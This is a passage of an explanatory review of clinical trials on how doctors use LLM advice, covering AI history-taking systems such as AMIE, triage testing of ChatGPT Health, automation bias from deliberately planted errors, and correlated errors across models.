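Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors got worse answers from GPT-4 because they gave it worse prompts. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the doctors had no training in writing prompts.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a more structured approach on the same six cases. They set up a version of GPT-4 to produce its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's and point out where the two differed. The 70 doctors pasted in the whole case, so they didn't have to think of good questions. One group saw the AI's assessment first and scored 85%. The other group answered first, revised their answers after seeing the AI's assessment, and scored 82%. Without the AI, the score was 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group's score with it.

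This supports the view that how doctors consult the AI matters, but does not isolate the cause. The 75% came from the second group's answers before they consulted the AI, so no separate group worked without AI throughout. Only 8% of these doctors were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The AI also made some answers worse. After the second group consulted it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

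Everett and colleagues also found that the AI was copying the doctors. They had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the same message contained that answer. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, its list matched a doctor's three initial diagnoses in 3% of cases.

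This is a problem for any tool that checks a clinician's plan, and it may be one reason AI Consult sometimes endorsed a wrong treatment in Nairobi. A simple precaution would be to have the LLM produce its own diagnosis before the software shows it the clinician's. A second opinion influenced by the first is less likely to catch a mistake, and its agreement may make the doctor overconfident.

Training is another possible remedy. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that 58 doctors completed after a course on AI. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional sources (adjusted difference 27.5 points, interval 22.8 to 32.2). The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

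Both groups had taken the course, so the trial shows the effect of giving trained doctors access to GPT-4o. It does not show the effect of training, although the researchers conclude that doctors need AI education. The gain may have been larger than in the United States because the starting score was lower, leaving more room for improvement. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that GPs and internists also scored higher when they used AI after a course. That study compared the same doctors before and after, had no control group, and counted only volunteers who finished both tests.

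### Right answers that doctors reject

Even when the model has the whole case and gives the right answer, the doctor may not accept it. The best evidence comes from the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, in which 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, worked on difficult written cases. One group had no AI. The other listed up to three diagnoses, saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could then revise the list. The correct diagnosis was among those listed in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with it. The figure for GPT-5 alone was 77.1%.

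Doctors corrected only 85 (48%) of the 178 answers that they first got wrong and GPT-5 got right. Prompting cannot explain this, because every doctor saw suggestions that the researchers had prepared in advance. Bentegeac and colleagues think that doctors filter the AI's suggestions through their existing reasoning. A doctor who has already ruled out a disease may rule it out again when the AI suggests it.

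These are wrongful overrides, but a doctor who accepted every suggestion would also accept the wrong ones. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. That offers limited reassurance, because GPT-5 was probably right in many of those 69 cases, and researchers have misled doctors by planting errors in an AI's advice.

The doctors with AI also did worse before they saw its suggestions, with 25.4% of their first answers correct, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. They may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could revise. They also had less experience (a median of ten years, compared with 15), so the gap could just reflect differences between the groups.

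In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes the first Goh trial as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, and concludes that AI has not improved doctors' performance in such diagnosis. That conclusion is out of date, because the trials in Pakistan and France both found large improvements and the more structured American trial found a smaller one.

The table compares the five trials. The last column shows how much of the gap between unaided doctors and the model closed when doctors could use it. For example, GPT-5 scored about 40 points higher than unaided doctors, and doctors who could use it scored about 20 points higher than unaided doctors, so they closed about half the gap.

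| Task and model | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, US, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management, US, GPT-4 | 36% | 43% | 44% | 91% |
| Diagnosis, US, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% | 58–83% |
| Diagnosis, Pakistan, GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | 83% | 71% |
| Kidney disease, mostly France, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

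Doctors closed a larger share of the gap with the customised GPT-4 than with GPT-5, so a better model does not guarantee that doctors will get more of its benefit. However, the shares are rough, the trials differ in their cases, doctors and scoring, and the kidney cases may have been harder to judge.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in the American diagnosis trials. Of the 19 points for each case, only four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The rest were for listing possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. An LLM writes such lists quickly and thoroughly, whereas a doctor who already knows the answer may not bother to write down every finding that supports it. This scoring can't explain the French result, which depended only on whether the right diagnosis was on the list.

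All five trials used written cases, which leave out much of what a doctor can contribute. If she and the model have the same facts and the model is more accurate, overruling it will usually make her answer worse. But with a real patient she can collect new facts, such as the blood pressure in each arm of a man with chest pain. This is a reason to keep the doctor, although some people think the harm from overruling the model is a reason to remove her.

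The gap could also be wider in a real clinic. The doctors in the first Goh trial spent about nine minutes on each case, without a patient present or others waiting.

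## AI that interviews the patient before the doctor does

In the Boston comparison and the trials of doctors with LLMs, the model worked from a case that clinicians had already put together. To replace a doctor for a whole visit, an AI tool must also take the patient's history, which means asking about symptoms, when they began, past illnesses and current drugs. Several systems now question patients directly, and researchers have tested two of them on people who were actually ill.

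### Twenty-five questions before a video visit

Cedars-Sinai Connect is an online clinic that Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, runs with the company K Health. A patient types a complaint into an app, and K Health's software asks about 25 questions in five minutes. It combines the answers with the patient's medical record to rank possible diagnoses and suggest prescriptions, tests and referrals. The software uses older machine-learning models and rules from medical guidelines, not an LLM. A doctor then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. The software therefore replaces the doctor in the first round of questions and helps her decide.

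*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's suggestions with the doctors' final decisions. People on both sides of the argument about removing the doctor cite this study.

Adults made 1,023 visits to the clinic for acute symptoms between 12 June and 14 July 2024. The researchers kept the 733 visits for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, because earlier work had found the software accurate on these. They then dropped 94 visits with incomplete records, 133 in which the software had withheld its advice, and 45 in which the clinician was not a doctor. This left 461 visits, 45% of the total.

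When the software is unsure whether a patient needs an emergency department, it withholds its advice and suggests only that the doctor consider sending the patient to one. This is a sensible precaution, but it left the comparison without the patients whose urgency was hardest to judge. Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, points out that the software withheld its advice in a fifth of visits even when the complaints were simple and the records complete.

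In 262 of the 461 visits, the doctor's diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals all matched the software's. Four experienced doctors rated the other 199 visits and a random 85 of the matching ones, which the researchers weighted to represent all 262. For each rated visit, at least two of the four read the patient's answers, the transcript of the video visit and both sets of decisions. The table shows their scores.

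| Rating | Software | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The software scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctor in 11.3%, and they tied in the rest. Urinary symptoms accounted for a fifth of the visits but about two-thirds of the software's net lead. Doctors often lost marks for treating a recurrent urinary infection without ordering a urine test. For respiratory symptoms, which made up most of the visits, the software scored higher in 15.9% and the doctor in 11.7%. Much of the software's advantage therefore came from following guidelines on urinary symptoms.

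The software's advice was potentially harmful in about 13 visits, and the doctor's decision was too in about eight of those. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a doctor's review would not have caught most of the software's worst mistakes.

### What the doctors saw and what the raters knew

Doctors had to scroll down to see the software's suggestions, and nobody knows how often they did. Caroline Goldzweig, a senior author on the study, calls this the study's "major uncertainty" in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai study finds AI tool could improve care*. If the doctors never looked, the study compares the software with unaided doctors. If they did, some disagreements are wrongful overrides, and some agreements may be doctors copying the software. The study therefore can't show that doctors ignore good advice, or that the advice improved their care.

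The raters also knew which decisions were the software's, because the two sets had different formats. The software's lead would have disappeared if raters who didn't know the source had reversed their preference in about 22 of the 96 visits where the software scored higher. That is a lot of reversals, but in 114 of the 199 visits where doctor and software differed, the first two raters disagreed so much that a third had to join them.

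K Health paid for the study. Eight of the 11 authors worked for the company, and its employees extracted and analysed data and helped with the rating. Dan Zeltzer of Tel Aviv University and Joshua Pevnick of Cedars-Sinai designed the study, and they and Goldzweig led the interpretation. But Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic, so Zeltzer was the only author who worked for neither organisation. The paper concludes that AI may help doctors decide, but K Health (2025) presented the study as a test of its "AI Physician", part of an effort to build the "best doctor in the world".

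The software was at a disadvantage because it gave its advice before the video visit, while the doctor decided after talking to the patient, and the raters had read that conversation. That makes its good scores impressive. But the study did not follow the patients afterwards, so it can't show whether the software's plans would have made them better.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is an LLM system that interviews patients. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, people trained to act as patients texted with AMIE or with primary care doctors. AMIE was better at diagnosis, but the doctors don't normally see patients by text chat.

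The next step was to try AMIE on real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited adults who had booked urgent appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston. Google's parent company funded the study. Peter Brodeur, who co-led it, also led the comparison on Boston emergency records.

Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Patients also needed English as their main language and a laptop or desktop computer. Of the 114 who started a conversation with AMIE, 100 finished, and 98 of those then saw a clinician.

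Patients messaged AMIE from home up to five days before the appointment. AMIE based its questions on the diagnoses under consideration and the information still missing. It then summarised the patient's account, invited corrections and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

A separate doctor supervised each conversation live and could stop it if the patient became distressed, asked to stop or seemed at risk of harm. The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, though by the rule of thumb used for the Haifa study, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. Supervisors spoke to three patients. They asked one about symptoms to rule out an emergency, clarified for another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's statement to the third that a past operation was still to come. In the first two cases,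 AMIE's questions or advice about emergencies were not enough for the supervisor.

Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed the patients' records and agreed on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 73 patients and came first for 55 (56%).

These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, and the treating clinician had usually been sent AMIE's list. AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the diagnosis the researchers scored it against. This influence is unlikely to explain most of the result, because AMIE's accuracy was still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

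AMIE also wrote a plan for each patient's tests and treatment, which the researchers did not show to the patient or the clinician. Other doctors rated the diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the clinicians without being told which were which. They guessed the source correctly in 59% of cases and declined to guess in 16%. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were rated more practical and cost-effective.

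The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, whereas AMIE had only the chat. Without an examination, there is good reason to order more tests, which may explain why AMIE's plans cost more. But many of the clinicians had also read AMIE's transcript, so the study doesn't show that AMIE matches clinicians who work without AMIE.

Clinicians completed surveys for 60 of the visits, and in 16 they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. In the other 44, they found it helpful in 75% and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, they compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend the visit checking facts instead of collecting them.

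Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the conversation. Many called AMIE empathetic and easy to understand, and most would be happy to use it again. But fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. A patient who doubts that the chat is private may not mention how much he drinks, which could leave the history incomplete. The real patients also gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies.

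### Adding a camera

A text chat can't show that a patient is limping or out of breath. In the Cedars-Sinai study, doctors on video sometimes corrected the software because they could see the problem, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye.

Google has since added video and voice to AMIE. One part of the system talks to the patient, a second plans what to ask next and a third detects visible and audible signs such as a cough. AMIE can also guide patients through simple examinations, such as holding out both arms to test for weakness. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with ten primary care doctors, using 15 actors to play the patients in 100 written cases. Evaluating doctors rated AMIE as good as or better than the primary care doctors in history taking, diagnosis, management and examination. The actors preferred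 AMIE's explanations but felt a better rapport with the primary care doctors, who had to keep their cameras off.

The cases included only signs that people can act, because an actor can fake a limp but not yellow skin or a burst blood vessel. Nagda and colleagues also report that AMIE has trouble with precise locations on the body, subtle emotions and fast movements. Trouble with fast movements would matter for a patient with vertigo, because the eye examination depends partly on spotting rapid flickering of the eyes.

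### When the patient leads the conversation

K Health's software and AMIE select the questions for the patient, but people who use an ordinary chatbot have to decide what to tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford, suggests that they do this badly. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain were given written medical cases and asked to imagine that they were the patient. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

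The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. When given the whole case directly, the LLMs named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants in each of the three LLM groups named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right action at most 44.2% of the time.

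People without an LLM had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using one, but there was no clear difference in how well the two groups chose what to do. On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". That fits the result for naming the condition but not the result for choosing what to do, which matters more for safety.

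The transcripts show where the right answer got lost. The table gives the share of cases in which each LLM mentioned a relevant condition.

| | Given the whole case | Talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Roughly 26 percentage points were lost in the conversation, and at least another 30 between the LLM's suggestions and the participant's final answer. The first loss is the one relevant to history taking. An AI that reports to a doctor avoids much of the second, because the doctor reads its suggestions directly, although the French kidney trial showed that doctors also pass over right answers.

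When Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, they found that 16 had begun with only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words and got opposite advice. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some of the loss may be less worrying, because a person who asks only what to do may get sound advice that doesn't name a condition.

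A chatbot that asked better questions would probably recover some of the missing facts. Participants mostly struggled to exchange information with LLMs that could already produce the right answer. All three LLMs date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but that alone may not help much.

### Acting out an illness

Participants in Oxford's study were paid £2.25 to work from a written description of an illness they did not have, and may have typed a few words from it and moved on. Someone with a terrible headache has more reason to answer carefully. If the LLM asks whether his neck is stiff, he can check, while a participant can only look for the answer in the text. The study may therefore exaggerate how much real patients would leave out.

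The bias could also be in the opposite direction. The written case gave participants the relevant facts in clear language, whereas a real patient has to notice them first and may be frightened or confused. Bean and colleagues used written cases to limit the risk to participants and to give each group the same task, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the stress of a real illness.

The objection applies more to the large gap between the LLM alone and the LLM with a participant than to the comparison between groups. That gap depends on how well people played their parts. In the comparison between groups, the people who searched the internet were acting too, and they still did better at naming conditions.

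It also applies to the studies that favour AI. AMIE's trained actors probably described their rehearsed cases more fully than most patients would. Developers often use a second LLM as the patient instead. When Bean and colleagues tried this with their own cases, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. The simulated results also did not predict which cases people would find hard. Google used simulated patients to develop AMIE, so its tests on real people are much stronger evidence than its simulations.

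The Boston clinic study is the best evidence that the failures in the Oxford study are avoidable. Real patients, about a third of whom seldom or never used chatbots, gave AMIE enough information for a good list of diagnoses. But AMIE led the conversation, and the patients had volunteered and knew that a doctor was watching. The two studies used different models and patients, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from better questions.

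### Advice on whether to go to the emergency department

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people on how urgently they need care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had said it was nothing serious, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency and could not ask questions first.

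ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. These responses covered only two conditions, each described with and without test results. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses.

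Irrelevant details sometimes changed its response. When a patient reported thoughts of taking an overdose, a banner with a crisis line always appeared if the message described only symptoms, but never if it also included normal blood test results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% depends heavily on how the test was set up. They gave the same 60 cases to six other LLMs and changed the format. The table shows how many of 12 answers sent the patient straight to an emergency department. Two LLMs judged the free-text answers, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

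| Emergency | Original format | Patient's own words, free answer | Patient's own words, one-letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The under-triage rate was 17% in the original format, 50% with free answers and 21% with one-letter answers. The free answers that counted as errors all told the patient to see someone that day. For ketoacidosis, they typically told the patient to check his blood sugar at once and go to an emergency department if it was high or he couldn't check it. The judges scored only the main recommendation, so they counted this as advice to wait. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers did not think the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, necessarily needed to go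 to an emergency department.

This is a good reason to distrust the 52% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but it doesn't show that the service is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they have withdrawn their earlier general claim that natural conversation fixes the models' triage. Conditional advice also depends on the patient taking the next step. In the Oxford study, people often failed to act on a correct suggestion already on their screen.

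Newer models still make some of these errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on written questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers before it gives advice. Such tests would be fairer, because triage normally involves questions, but they wouldn't show whether a frightened person at home would give the scripted answers.

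### What comes out in a second conversation

Patients sometimes tell a doctor something different from what they told a chat. At Cedars-Sinai, some mentioned a recent COVID infection only on video, or contradicted what they had typed about being short of breath. In about seven visits, the raters gave such changes as the main reason the doctor did better. That number is small, but the raters could count only changes that came out on video and affected the score.

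A chat can also reveal a concern the clinic missed. Two of the Boston conversations ended early because the patient's real concern turned out to be pregnancy in one and mental health in the other. Neither concern matched the reason recorded for the appointment.

An AI that leads the interview can therefore collect enough information from a mildly ill adult who types well to suggest the right diagnosis most of the time. It is less clear how much the AI misses, because none of these studies had an AI and a clinician question the same patient independently and then compared the facts each obtained. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* mentions an ongoing nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider.

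Patients who are sicker than they sound are the hardest to study. Nobody in the Boston study went on to emergency care, so it couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise someone who needed it. If one in 50 patients needed emergency care, researchers would have to enrol about 5,000 to see about 100 of them, and AMIE would have to question patients before a nurse had sent the obvious emergencies to hospital.

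## Doctors given wrong advice: the Lahore trials

GPT-5 was probably right too often for the French kidney trial to test how well doctors resist wrong advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan set a harder test by deliberately putting errors into the advice.

### Errors planted in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations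 for three of the six cases. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). As in the first Goh trial, most marks were for reasoning rather than the final diagnosis, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The errors affected the final diagnosis too, with doctors' first-choice diagnosis right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

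The raw difference between the two average scores is only 11.6 points, compared with 14.0 after adjustment. As in the Nairobi trial, the adjustment allows for chance differences between the groups, and with 22 doctors in each, one group could easily have had stronger doctors. If the doctors who got the flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others on identical advice, the errors lowered their scores by 14.0 points. This probably explains why the two figures differ, though some doctors may also have run out of time before finishing every case, which would leave the groups with a different mix of easy and hard cases.

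The 14 points are an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, they lowered scores in the flawed cases by about 28 points. On the same assumption, the doctors' first choice was still right in about 62% of the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. If the errors harmed only the doctors who consulted it, they lowered those doctors' scores in the flawed cases by about 40 points.

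### What planted errors can and can't show

Because the researchers assigned the errors at random, the trial is good evidence that wrong advice made the answers worse than right advice would have. It doesn't show that doctors would have done better without the AI, because no group worked without it. If a doctor misses a diagnosis after reading wrong advice, but would have missed it anyway, she has lost the help that right advice would have given her, but the wrong advice didn't cause her mistake.

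Doctors with only conventional sources scored 42.6% in the earlier Pakistani trial of GPT-4o, far below the 73.3% that the Lahore doctors scored with advice that was wrong half the time. This comparison is weak because the two trials used different doctors, but the flawed advice was quite possibly still better than none.

Unlike the Lahore trial, a Spanish study of simulated primary care compared doctors' diagnoses when they could and couldn't see an AI's wrong suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors questioned simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only 140. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could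 see it (57%) and 19 of the 47 where they couldn't (40%).

Many of the doctors who seemed misled by the AI would therefore probably have made the same error without it. The remaining gap, an adjusted difference of 17 points (interval −2.7 to 36.8), could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

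Real errors are also rarer than those in Lahore. In the Nairobi safety evaluation, reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the LLM's responses. At that rate, a loss of 28 points per flawed case would lower the average score by only about two points. But a doctor who has seen 50 sound recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully than a doctor who has noticed two errors in her first four cases.

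Sánchez describes an experiment that gives some idea of how much harm misplaced trust can do. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

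The kind of error also matters. The Lahore researchers chose mistakes that a trained doctor could recognise. An LLM's own mistakes probably cluster in cases that are unusual or where the notes omit something important, and the doctor may not know the answer in those cases either. Doctors in a real clinic can at least examine the patient. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, doctors who had a chatbot's report on the patient wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors without one. The doctors who had reports evidently didn't copy them, though some may have barely read them.

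In the experiments in *Do as AI say*, doctors often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether the researchers said it came from an AI system or from a person.

### Training and experience

Like the earlier Pakistani trial, this one included only doctors who had taken an AI course, so it can't show whether the course helped. But it shows that doctors remain vulnerable to errors they should be able to recognise, even after 20 hours of training that included practice in evaluating AI output.

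Medical experience seems to give some protection against wrong advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely to follow wrong advice, and to stick to a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. This makes sense, because a clinician has to know something about ear infections to tell good advice from bad. A course on LLMs can warn junior doctors that the advice may be wrong, but it can't show them which advice is wrong.

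### A traffic light from three models

Qazi's university has designed a follow-up trial of a warning signal meant to keep doctors from relying too heavily on AI advice. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the plan for about 50 doctors but gives no results. Each doctor gets six cases with recommendations from GPT-5.1, three of which contain planted errors. Half of the doctors also see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and a coloured signal beside each recommendation.

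Three LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the colour. The colour is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy and orange if it is above, unless all three ratings are 100%, which makes it green. The table shows how this would work if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, an invented figure.

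| Confidence ratings | Average | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 70% | 85% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 76% | 92% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

Such a signal could direct a busy doctor's attention to the patients who most need it. For example, 15 of 100 recommendations might be wrong, with ten of those errors among the 20 recommendations marked red. If she checked those 20, she would find ten errors, compared with about three if she checked 20 at random.

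Averaging can hide a useful disagreement, though. In the second row, one model's confidence is low, but the doctor sees the same orange as she would if all three were at 92%. Orange might also become so common that doctors ignore it, since green requires 100% confidence from all three. The 90% figure comes from test questions, which are usually tidier than real cases, so it may lead doctors to overestimate how well the model will do in their clinic.

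The trial can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the accuracy figure, because the same doctors get both.

### When the models share a mistake

The signal fails when all three models make the same mistake, and LLMs often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions with three wrong options each. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than the one-third of the time expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Three of the best models from different companies are therefore less independent than they might seem.

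The models can also be confident in a mistake they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong. If GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually chose it again when asked repeatedly.

Models show the same pattern on medical questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions and combined some of the models into groups of three. All three members of a group chose the same wrong answer to about 6% of the questions. Across the 34 models, answers were nearly as consistent when they were dangerously wrong (a score of 88%) as when they were right (95%).

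Suppose an AI tool gives wrong advice about 15 patients in 100, and the rating models make the same mistake about six of them. The signal can then warn the doctor about nine at most. For the other six, it may show orange or even green, and she may check less carefully than she would have with no signal.

Planted errors probably make the signal look better than it would be in a clinic. GPT-5.1 has a good chance of giving a low rating to a mistake that researchers insert into its advice, because it would not have made that recommendation itself, but it is more likely to rate its own mistakes highly. A fairer test would use cases that the model got wrong, though the researchers would need a large set of cases to find enough of them.

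Giving the models better information may reduce harmful errors more than adding more models. When Wind and colleagues supplied a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer, the rate of potentially harmful errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. Clinics don't have such explanations for their patients, but they could arrange for models to retrieve passages from a radiology reference site, which lowered the rate only to 9.6%. Having groups of three models vote did not reduce the rate below that of the best model in each group.

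### Citations that convince

Many medical LLMs now cite their sources so that doctors can check the answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, CORA, with 46 doctors who treat skin conditions. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

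The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, about one in 23 of the answers they had right at the start. But CORA agreed with most of those initially right answers, so they were not at risk from bad advice. When the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor changed to a wrong answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35%). The other six changes from right to wrong happened when CORA had also given the right answer, so bad advice can't explain them.

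Whether the doctors thought the citations supported CORA made a large difference, as the table shows.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor corrected the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor lost the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The doctors had reason to trust the citations. CORA's answer was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question thought the citations supported it, compared with 66% when most did not. The problem was passages that covered the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer. A doctor who has read such a passage may think she has checked the advice when she has only confirmed that it is on the right topic.

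The study can't show that the citations changed the doctors' minds. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. Every doctor saw citations, so there was no comparison with CORA's answers alone. Some doctors may also have improved just by thinking about the question again. The most worrying figure, 15 of 23, is based on few decisions.

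Rejections of good advice far outnumbered losses of this kind. The doctors kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where CORA could have corrected it. Clinicians in Nairobi also often left sound advice unused.

### Showing the reasoning

In *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System*, Ahn, Park and colleagues tested whether emergency doctors benefit from seeing the basis for an AI's advice. They randomly assigned 118 Korean doctors with recent emergency experience to diagnose three written cases with AI suggestions and the rationale for them, with suggestions alone, or with no AI. Reviewers scored the diagnoses for appropriateness from one to five. The average score was 4.07 with AI and 3.99 without it. The difference was barely statistically significant and too small to matter much.

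Seeing the references did not significantly change doctors' trust in the AI, their satisfaction or their willingness to accept its recommendations. That doesn't settle whether references help doctors catch mistakes, because there were almost no mistakes to catch. Four emergency specialists had reviewed the AI's suggestions and found practically all of them either in line with guidelines or clinically valid. Ahn and colleagues also don't report separate diagnostic scores for the groups with and without the rationale.

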